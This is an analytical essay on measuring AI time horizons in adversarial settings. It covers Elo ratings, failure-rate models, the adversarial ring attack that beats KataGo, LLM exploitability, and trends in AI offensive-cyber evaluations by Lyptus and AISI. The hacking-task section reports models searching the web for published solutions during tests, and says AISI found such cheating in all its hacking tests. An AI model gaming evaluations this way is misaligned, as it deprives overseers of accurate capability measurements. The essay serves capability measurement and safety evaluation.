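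AI time horizons on work inside companies may also lag behind those on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% time horizons implied by benchmark scores at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### Does one common factor drive progress?

There is also an indirect argument that the trend should carry over. If a model that is better at one kind of task is nearly always better at all the others, progress on software should come with progress on tasks nobody has measured, including adversarial ones.

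The best evidence for this comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's current description). It gives more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. A model's score on the index predicts most of its individual benchmark scores well, even though the benchmarks test many different things.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum, or component, accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works as a measure of general ability. Balrog, a collection of single-player games, had a weight of 0.27, between those of two coding benchmarks,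 which suggests that skill at games is at least somewhat related to skill at coding.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as its rank on another maths test would.

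These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A fairer check would compare models released within a few months of each other, but there is much less data for that.

More importantly for time horizons, a rank correlation contains no information about growth rates. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months in one domain and every 20 months in another, and each new model beats the last in both. The rank correlation would be 1, but after two years the first time horizon would have grown 64-fold and the second 2.3-fold. The common factor is a reason to expect some progress on adversarial tasks, but we can't infer from it whether the doubling time will be similar to the one for software.

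Whether the common factor extends to new domains depends on where it comes from. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Performance on adversarial tasks would improve without special effort in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would improve only if developers worked on those tasks.

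Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents and operating computers but relatively poor at video and very hard maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. The method may understate such differences because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which tends to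 make the data look more uniform.

Leading models still showed some specialisation in 2026, though the differences between them were modest. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 on the maths version, but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software version. According to Epoch AI, the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the software version rises at a similar pace, Astra was less than three months behind. That is much shorter than the two-year lag for computer use in METR's study, but a program can check the answers in both maths and software.

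AI performance is more uneven outside those domains. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI abilities as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. The second weakness would hurt an AI facing an opponent, who can exploit an error before the AI has a chance to correct it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

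The common factor makes it unlikely that models would improve quickly at software tasks but not at all at adversarial ones. It is a weak basis for predicting how fast they will improve at adversarial tasks, particularly if developers don't train for them. Epoch AI suggests testing the deep view with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't seen in training, to see whether its scores still follow general ability. A contest against an adaptive opponent would be a good candidate, if researchers could work out what its time horizon means.

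## How an adaptive opponent changes what a time horizon means

Human time can stand in for difficulty on software tasks because longer tasks are usually harder. Against an adaptive opponent, difficulty depends on how well the opponent plays, so the length of a game doesn't show how hard it is to win. A chess game with an hour on the clock lasts about an hour against either a beginner or a grandmaster, but an average club player can easily beat the beginner and has no realistic chance against the grandmaster.

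Comparing short games with long ones doesn't give a time horizon. Switching from 10-minute games to one-hour games gives both players more time to think, so two evenly matched players still each score half the points. A plot of success against game length would be nearly flat, with a slope well below METR's cut-off, no matter how many games were timed.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of this objection. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Some tasks are hard because of other people, and the post's example is persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. The objection is weaker than it sounds for software tasks, because how long they take humans predicts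 where AIs fail, but nobody has shown that this holds for contests.

The blog post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes two reasons why long software tasks are hard. They have more steps, so there are more chances to make a fatal error, and the steps are also harder. In chess, by contrast, a stronger opponent makes good moves much harder to find without necessarily making the game longer.

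### Ratings in place of task lengths

Chess players judge the difficulty of a game by the opponent's rating. The Elo system gives every player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

E is player A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A should score 91% against an opponent rated 400 points lower, 9% against one rated 400 points higher, and 0.1% against one rated 1,200 points higher.

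This is the same logistic curve that METR fits, with the opponent's rating in place of the logarithm of task length. The two scales even happen to be similar. An extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78, while doubling the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 1.82, if the slope is 0.6. One doubling therefore improves the odds about as much as 104 rating points. (Only the odds are comparable. A model whose software time horizon has doubled hasn't gained 104 points at chess.)

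A gain of 100 Elo points raises a player's expected score from 50% to 64% against an opponent that doesn't improve. If the opponent also gains 100 points, the expected score stays at 50%. After five years of gaining 100 points a year, the player would score 95% against the opponent that didn't improve, but still 50% against one that improved at the same rate.

Software benchmark tasks stay the same as models improve. A bug from 2023 is no harder to fix in 2026, so any improvement in a model shows up in its score. In a price war, however, the rival may have bought the same model. Whether the growth on software tasks carries over therefore depends partly on the opponent. AI could improve rapidly against people who play as they do today, while companies that all use the latest AI gain no advantage over each other.

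Elo ratings are also purely relative, since adding 500 points to everyone changes no prediction. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, sets its lowest-rated chess model to zero. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues warn in *Game Arena* (2026) that models come and go so quickly that ratings are hard to compare over time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had a better anchor because it studied Hex, a board game that a program can play perfectly on small boards, so perfect play can serve as the zero point. Chess and business have no perfect player, so the best available anchors are opponents that are kept unchanged.

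### Constant failure rates

Ratings describe how strong an opponent is, but they don't explain how an agent comes to fail. The simplest account comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% time horizon, much as a radioactive sample decays:

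P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Ord calls the 50% time horizon the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a two-hour half-life should complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour ones. The 80% time horizon is about 0.32 times as long as the 50% one, and the 99% time horizon is about a seventieth as long.

Failure rates would be constant if tasks had many steps and failing any one of them ruined the attempt. A constant failure rate fitted METR's data reasonably well, which Ord took as a hint that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

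In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, which we can write as

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the agent with the two-hour time horizon would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks instead of 6%. A person with the same time horizon and k at 0.37 would complete 31%.

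But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the shape of the curve doesn't establish how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a high constant failure rate and half have a low one. Few agents complete a long task with the high rate, so nearly all successes on long tasks come from the low-rate kind. The combined curve then looks as if the failure rate declines during a task, even though it is constant in every task.

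Running the same task twice helps test whether an agent's failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, the agent should succeed twice on a task as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. Zhao found that double successes were more common than that for the five frontier models in METR's original data. The failure rate might rise during a task, or human time might be only a loose measure of difficulty. Both explanations rest on assumptions that nobody can verify from METR's data, and on the newer task suite the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

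When tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, a benchmark contains a mix of easy and hard ones, but an opponent in a contest can pick the hard ones.

### Steering an agent into its weak spots

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent's task consists of many steps, and a single failure ends the attempt. The agent fails on 1% of steps in ordinary situations and on 10% in weak ones, such as positions it rarely met in training. Weak situations make up 1% of all steps, so the average failure rate per step is

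0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0109

The agent has a 50% chance of surviving about 63 steps (ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.0109)). If an opponent always steers it into situations where it is weak, its failure rate is 10% on every step, and it has a 50% chance of surviving only about 7 steps.

| | Steps survived at even odds, no opponent | Steps survived at even odds, opponent always steers |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 63 | 7 |
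| Ordinary failures halved | 116 | 7 |
| Both kinds of failure halved | 127 | 14 |

If each new model halves both kinds of failure, the two figures grow at about the same rate. The gap stays roughly tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling the adversarial figure would trail by about 13 months. If new models halve only the ordinary failures, the non-adversarial figure nearly doubles at first and the adversarial figure doesn't move.

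A developer could easily halve only the ordinary failures without noticing. Without an opponent, just one failure in eleven happens in a weak situation, so a developer who starts with the most common failures will mostly fix ordinary ones. Test results would keep improving for a long time, until the horizon levelled off at about 690 steps, when no ordinary failures remained and only weak situations stopped the agent.

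Real opponents rarely have full control over which situations the agent faces. An opponent who can steer it into a weak situation on a tenth of the steps reduces the 63 steps to 36. The opponent must also find the weak spots. An opponent with a fixed routine may never find them, but an adaptive one who finds a weak spot can return to it in every game. The example also leaves out recovery, but a chess player can survive a blunder if the opponent misses it.

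### A blind spot in superhuman Go

The best real example of such a weak spot is in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

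The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Searching longer helped KataGo only somewhat. It still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions per move.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions like these to its training. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original, fixed attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then let the attacker train again. Using only 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the attacker raised its win rate from zero back up to 92% with a slight variation on its original strategy.

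Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence, in which KataGo learned to beat each attacker before the next one appeared. A new attacker, with under 5% of the final defender's computing power, still won 81% of games when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Most effective attacks were versions of the same ring. KataGo learned to avoid only the versions it had met, though amateurs can easily learn to avoid the ring.

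This looks a lot like halving only the ordinary failures. KataGo had become superhuman at ordinary Go but still had a weakness that a novice could understand. Go is only one game, though, and KataGo is a specialised program trained mostly by playing against itself. The attackers could also query its neural network and play unlimited practice games against a frozen copy, which a company's rivals may not be able to do.

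### Cycles

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single rating per player cannot describe this cycle.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, everyone scores 50% overall and gets the same rating, so the Elo formula wrongly predicts an even result in every game. Now suppose A and B play each other nine times as often as the other pairs do. A's rating settles about 155 points above B's, with C halfway between, although nobody plays any differently. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that long-run ratings depend on who plays whom when results don't fit a single ranking.

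Adding near-copies of a player can distort ratings too, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). AI companies often release several versions of one model, so a rating list might reward a model for beating several versions of the same opponent. A low-ranked model can also beat some of the models ranked above it. In Game Arena's poker tournament, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came last of ten but won 65% of its matches against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

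How much cycles matter may depend on skill. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes many real games as shaped like a spinning top, with the most cycles at middling skill and the fewest at the highest skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many cycles among human players rated 1300 to 1700, and suggests that players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different styles. If AIs follow the same pattern, cycles should become rarer as AIs improve. But Wang and colleagues found a cycle that included KataGo, which plays well above any human, so this pattern may not be reliable.

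### Exploitability

Exploitability measures an agent's worst case, which is how much more an opponent can win by playing the best response to that agent than it would win if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, perfect play earns zero on average. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every round. Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25. Someone who plays all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

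An agent can be hard to exploit and still win little. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even a child who always plays rock. An adaptive opponent would notice the child's habit and then win every round. An agent in a real contest has to exploit others' habits without developing its own, and neither average win rate nor exploitability measures both.

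Current language models can be exploited even in decisions that take people a few seconds. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models on a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Raising the prize for matching on one option did not change the first player's best strategy, which was to choose each option half the time. At the highest prize, the models picked the option with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, about as often as people do. An opponent who knew that a model did this 97% of the time would earn about 31% more than if both sides played perfectly.

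Many of the models worked out the correct mixture of options in their reasoning but then simply chose one instead of randomizing. Giving them a random number generator helped, though some seldom used it when the prize was high. Even with the generator, four of the models could be exploited for a gain of 4% to 14% by an opponent who had seen a sample of their choices. Foster found no reliable gain against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The generator removed most of the weakness in these two models, although Foster didn't test opponents who learn during play.

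Larger models aren't necessarily harder to beat. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in a seeker-and-hider game against an opponent that reasons about how the other player learns. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one in both roles. This is weak evidence because prompts and budgets differed, and Qwen2.5 is far behind current models.

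Nobody can calculate the best response in complicated games such as Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Researchers instead train an attacker against a frozen agent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model steadily learned to exploit a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was many times larger but used little reasoning. The same training failed against agents that played a form of tit-for-tat, because the attacker could do no better than cooperate with them.

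Training can also make an AI harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), as an AI practised the bluffing game Liar's Poker against itself, the average reward of attackers playing against it fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 per round. An attacker that won every round through a successful bid would average 2. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained with opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone. But one attacker's failure is only weak evidence that an AI is hard to exploit, because a different attacker might succeed. KataGo still had its blind spot after practising extensively against itself.

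### What an adversarial time horizon could measure

Preparation time is the most direct replacement for task length. Researchers would record how long skilled people have to study each of a range of opponents that don't adapt before they beat it half the time. An AI could then prepare for the same opponents, and researchers could fit the usual curve to its results. An AI with a 20-hour time horizon would have an even chance against an opponent that takes a skilled person 20 hours to learn to beat half the time.

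A benchmark called AAArena already has many of the parts needed to measure time horizons in competitive games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,920 programs that people wrote for 12 games in a university competition, and froze the programs and their ratings. An AI writes its own program for a game, chooses practice opponents, studies replays and revises the code between matches. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 working through Claude Code, reached first place in six of the games. If researchers knew how many hours the human contestants spent on their programs, they could try to turn these rankings into time horizons.

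More practice did not always help in AAArena. Yang and colleagues tripled the practice budget of another model, GLM-5.3, in four games where it had done badly. Its best result improved in two and stayed the same in the other two. Preparation time would be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI that stops learning after the first few dozen matches.

Published tricks are another problem for this measure. Before Wang and colleagues' work, even a top professional might have prepared for years without beating KataGo regularly. Afterwards, an expert could do so by studying the ring trick, so the preparation time dropped even though KataGo hadn't changed.

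Time handicaps would be easier to run. The AI gets a fixed time per move, and researchers increase the person's time until the two are evenly matched. If the person needs an hour per move, the AI's time horizon at that game is one hour. This works only if extra thinking eventually makes up the difference. Even with an enormous amount of search, KataGo lost most of its games to a player that amateurs can beat, so there may be no handicap that evens the game when one side has a blind spot.

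Rating gained per year is the easiest measure to collect, because many games already have ratings. It needs frozen reference opponents, because if all the players improved together, their ratings could stay flat. It also has to be converted into time to be compared with software time horizons. If doubling a person's thinking time were worth 70 rating points, an AI that gained 210 points a year would double its time horizon every four months. If doubling the time were worth 140 points, the same AI would take eight months per doubling. The conversion rate affects the result as much as the assumed slope did in METR's comparison of domains.

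Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, need a separate check. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on a Chinese chess AI, compares whole populations of players instead of individuals. For language models, this would mean playing this year's models as a group against last year's, so that a new model wouldn't count as progress just for beating its immediate predecessor.

All these measures mostly show how well an AI attacks or competes. To measure defence, researchers could reverse the preparation-time measure and record how long a skilled team needs to find a reliable way to beat the AI. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar measure for automated attackers, based on the computing power needed to train one that succeeds. Measuring the effort needed to beat the AI seems the most informative option for adversarial tasks, because the attacker is free to adapt. If the time needed to break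 new models doubled every few months, that would be good evidence that robustness was growing along with ability. The result would still depend on the attackers' skill, so researchers would need equally capable teams every year.

A short literature search found no published time-horizon trend against adaptive opponents under any of these definitions. AAArena's opponents never change during a run, and Yang and colleagues leave opponents that do to future work.

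## Hacking tasks with no live defender

Outside general software, researchers have measured time horizons most thoroughly for offensive cybersecurity, the work of breaking into computer systems. Hacking is adversarial, but in most tests the target doesn't react while the AI works, and a program can usually check right away whether the attack has succeeded. These tests can show whether the software trend carries over to a different skill, but not whether it holds against an opponent who adapts.

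Three research groups have published trends for hacking tasks. Their estimates of the recent doubling time range from 4.7 to 5.7 months, but they disagree much more about how long the time horizons are.

### Three estimates of the growth rate

Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, made the first estimate of AI time horizons on hacking tasks in July 2025 as a hobby project. He ran nine models released since 2019 on 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The shortest tasks ask for a single terminal command and take an expert about a second. The longest come from capture-the-flag contests, where competitors break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The first team to solve the hardest of these took 25 hours. Using METR's method, Peters found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, and that it had been doubling about every five months.

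It was a rough study, as Peters says himself. Each model got one attempt per task and at most 25 uses of its tools. Peters had real contest times for only one of the benchmarks, with 40 tasks, and estimated most of the other human times with an AI's help. The small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3, which he attributes to chance. He also caught models searching the web for published solutions, and had to restrict their network access. (Cheating is a wider problem in this field. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding it in all of its own tests of hacking ability.)

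Peters then founded Lyptus Research, a non-profit, and extended the study with about $70,000 in grants. Lyptus added two benchmarks based on vulnerabilities in real software, and ten security professionals helped set the human times for the 291 tasks. In the results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two newest American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

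The 9.8-month doubling time makes progress in hacking look much slower than in software over the long run, but it depends heavily on the oldest model, GPT-2. GPT-2 had a time horizon of 30 seconds on these hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On METR's software tasks, it had a time horizon of two seconds. Going from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours over seven years takes 8.5 doublings, or one every 9.8 months. Starting from two seconds would take 12.4 doublings, or one every 6.8 months, which is close to METR's long-run rate for software. Most of the difference could therefore be due to how one very weak model did on the shortest tasks.

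The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-funded of the three series and reports time horizons at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

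Two models then beat the new trend by a wide margin. AISI's suite had six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The suite had become too easy to settle the question, because a model that completes all the longest tasks could have almost any longer time horizon. Epoch AI found the same problem in several of the benchmarks first used to compare these two models, where scores were so close to the maximum that they hid a large difference in ability.

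### Comparison with software

The three groups disagree about whether time horizons are growing faster on hacking or software tasks. Peters found a doubling time of five months for hacking, which is shorter than the seven months METR had found for software at the time. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, about twice as long as METR's 89 days for software from the same starting year. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons for software have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with every 4.7 months for AISI's own hacking tasks.

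AISI's comparison is the fairest because it uses the same success rate and nearly the same period for both domains. The two doubling times differ by half a month, which is well within the uncertainty. Some of the agreement is to be expected, though, because METR's software suite includes cybersecurity tasks. The latest software doubling time, 3.6 months according to Kinniment and colleagues, is a little shorter than AISI's 4.7 months, but AISI's figure leaves out the two models that exceeded its trend.

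The levels are easier to compare one model at a time, so the table lists results from Peters, AISI and Lyptus, in that order, beside METR's software time horizons for the same models.

| Model | Limit in the hacking test | Success rate | Hacking | Software | Software ÷ hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25 tool uses | 50% | 6 minutes | 79 minutes | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.3 |
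| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 million tokens | 50% | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million tokens | 50% | 3.1 hours | 6.5 hours | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 million tokens | 50% | 10.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 0.6 |

The software figures for o4-mini and Sonnet 4.5 come from METR's original suite and the others from the larger one.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on software tasks in August 2025. The best models reached just over three hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks in February 2026, so hacking trailed software by about six months. The formula for equal growth rates gives a lag of eight months, using METR's doubling time of 131 days. Neither estimate is precise. Cotra reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 on software, which puts the lag anywhere from 3 to 19 months at the same doubling time.

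Peters's figures give a longer lag. The time horizon on software tasks passed six minutes between November 2023 and June 2024, depending on which of METR's task suites is used, so hacking was 12 to 19 months behind in June 2025.

If Peters's trend had continued, the best time horizon in February 2026 would have been about 18 minutes. Lyptus found ten times that. Progress faster than the trend may account for part of the difference, but the two studies also gave the models different limits and measured human time in different ways, and either change could have a very large effect. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that hacking caught up by half a year or more in the eight months between the two sets of models.

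### The effect of token budgets

Evaluators usually cap how many tokens (chunks of text) an AI may read and write per attempt, and raising the cap can lengthen its measured time horizon. Lyptus's main results use a cap of two million tokens. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a larger effect over a wider range of token budgets. The best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million.

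The two results agree quite well. Lyptus multiplied the budget by 5 and the time horizon grew 3.4-fold, while AISI multiplied it by 20 and the time horizon grew 7-fold. Each doubling of the budget therefore made the time horizon roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times longer.

With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking time horizon was half as long as its software time horizon, but with ten million it was 1.6 times as long. The larger budget is probably the fairer basis for comparison, because METR checks whether models had enough tokens when it reviews its software runs.

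The 10.5-hour figure may be a little high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the Lyptus study, says it came from re-running the tasks that the model had failed. If that is right, the model had a second try as well as a larger budget, and could not lose its earlier successes. A second try by itself probably doesn't help much. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of security work on real software, found that agents that failed a task overwhelmingly failed it again without guidance, because they tended to repeat their mistakes.

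AISI's 14-hour estimate for an 80% success rate warrants more caution because it relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes people 12 hours.

Token caps cut off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. In joint work with Irregular, a security company, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Attempts with the 50-million-token budget cost around $10 on average. CyberGym-E2E found a similar effect when it limited spending instead of tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of tasks at $5 each and 19.2% at $10.

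The token budget also changes the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the year to mid-2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to 2.9 months. This difference in growth rate is larger than the one between hacking and software in AISI's comparison.

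A fixed token cap is still useful, because without one the success rates on AISI's suite were too high to calculate a time horizon. But hacking ability then has more than one valid growth rate, depending on the cap. The rate at a small fixed budget describes how much more a model can do with a given number of tokens. The rate at a large budget is closer to what a patient, well-funded attacker would see.

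Larger budgets may help less on other kinds of task. AISI found that performance on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget for every model. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, and may help less when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. An undefended target provides close to ideal feedback, because the AI can try something, see whether it worked and try again, and a failed attempt only uses more tokens.

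### Whose time sets the length of a task

Peters set the length of each of his longest tasks to the time the first team took to solve it in an international contest. He also used these times as the reference for estimating the lengths of many of the others. METR instead uses the average time of individual professionals. The fastest of many expert teams will nearly always beat a typical expert working alone, so the same task counts as shorter in Peters's data, which also makes the AI's time horizon shorter.

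This could plausibly account for most of the 13-fold gap, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. Peters thinks the contest times could explain much of the gap, but also suggests that hacking may really be harder for AIs. One wrong step can ruin an attack and leave little sign of what went wrong, whereas a programmer can usually find and fix an error.

If the gap comes from the choice of human times, it isn't evidence about AI ability. If it comes from unforgiving tasks with little feedback, the same weakness should appear in many contests. Lyptus found a much smaller gap using times that professionals helped to set, which favours the first explanation. This doesn't settle the matter, because Lyptus also used different tasks, newer models and a different limit on each attempt.

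AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed attempts at the six longest tasks. METR's human times for long software tasks have the same weakness. Such estimates can change substantially. AISI's researchers first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete one of its simulated networks, and later raised the estimate to roughly 20. That increase equals about half a doubling of the time horizon, or about two and a half months of progress at AISI's rate.

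As with software, the estimated growth rate is most at risk from errors that mainly affect the longest tasks, because the newest models differ from older ones mostly on those tasks.

### Long attacks on networks that don't react

Most tasks in these suites test one skill at a time. To test whether models can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an intruder has to complete many steps in order. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps. AISI has too few ranges to calculate time horizons from them, but they are the longest hacking tests in any of the three series.

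Progress on these tasks has been fast. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models at a budget of ten million tokens. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. That is more than two-thirds of the steps, but it covers only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the whole task, so counting steps makes the AI look closer to finishing than it was.

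Two months later, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. In the earlier comparison, no model had got past the third of seven steps on that range.

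Long attacks may still be harder for AIs than their results on short tasks suggest. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched the older Opus 4.5. That put it about four months behind the leading models on single skills and seven on a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the range result as weaker evidence because there are so few ranges. It also leaves open whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or lose track of a long plan.

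AISI's newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

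It's hard to convert a jump like this into a time horizon. On METR's fitted curve, with a slope of 0.6, going from a 10% success rate to 90% takes 7.3 doublings, which would make the time horizon about 160 times longer, and nobody thinks that happened in a few months. A range is only one task, and an AI's repeated runs at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so the success rate on one range can jump without that much growth in the time horizon. Zero Energy shows that the newest models can do something earlier ones couldn't, but we would need many ranges of different lengths to measure how quickly the time horizon for whole attacks is growing.

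The test was also easier than breaking into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version, although those safeguards affect who can use the model's hacking ability more than how strong it is.

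The lack of a security team matters most for adversarial tasks. Zero Energy's security controls make it a better test than The Last Ones, but its designers chose them in advance, much as they would a fixed list of malicious inputs. AISI said in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. An AI therefore had no need to avoid detection.

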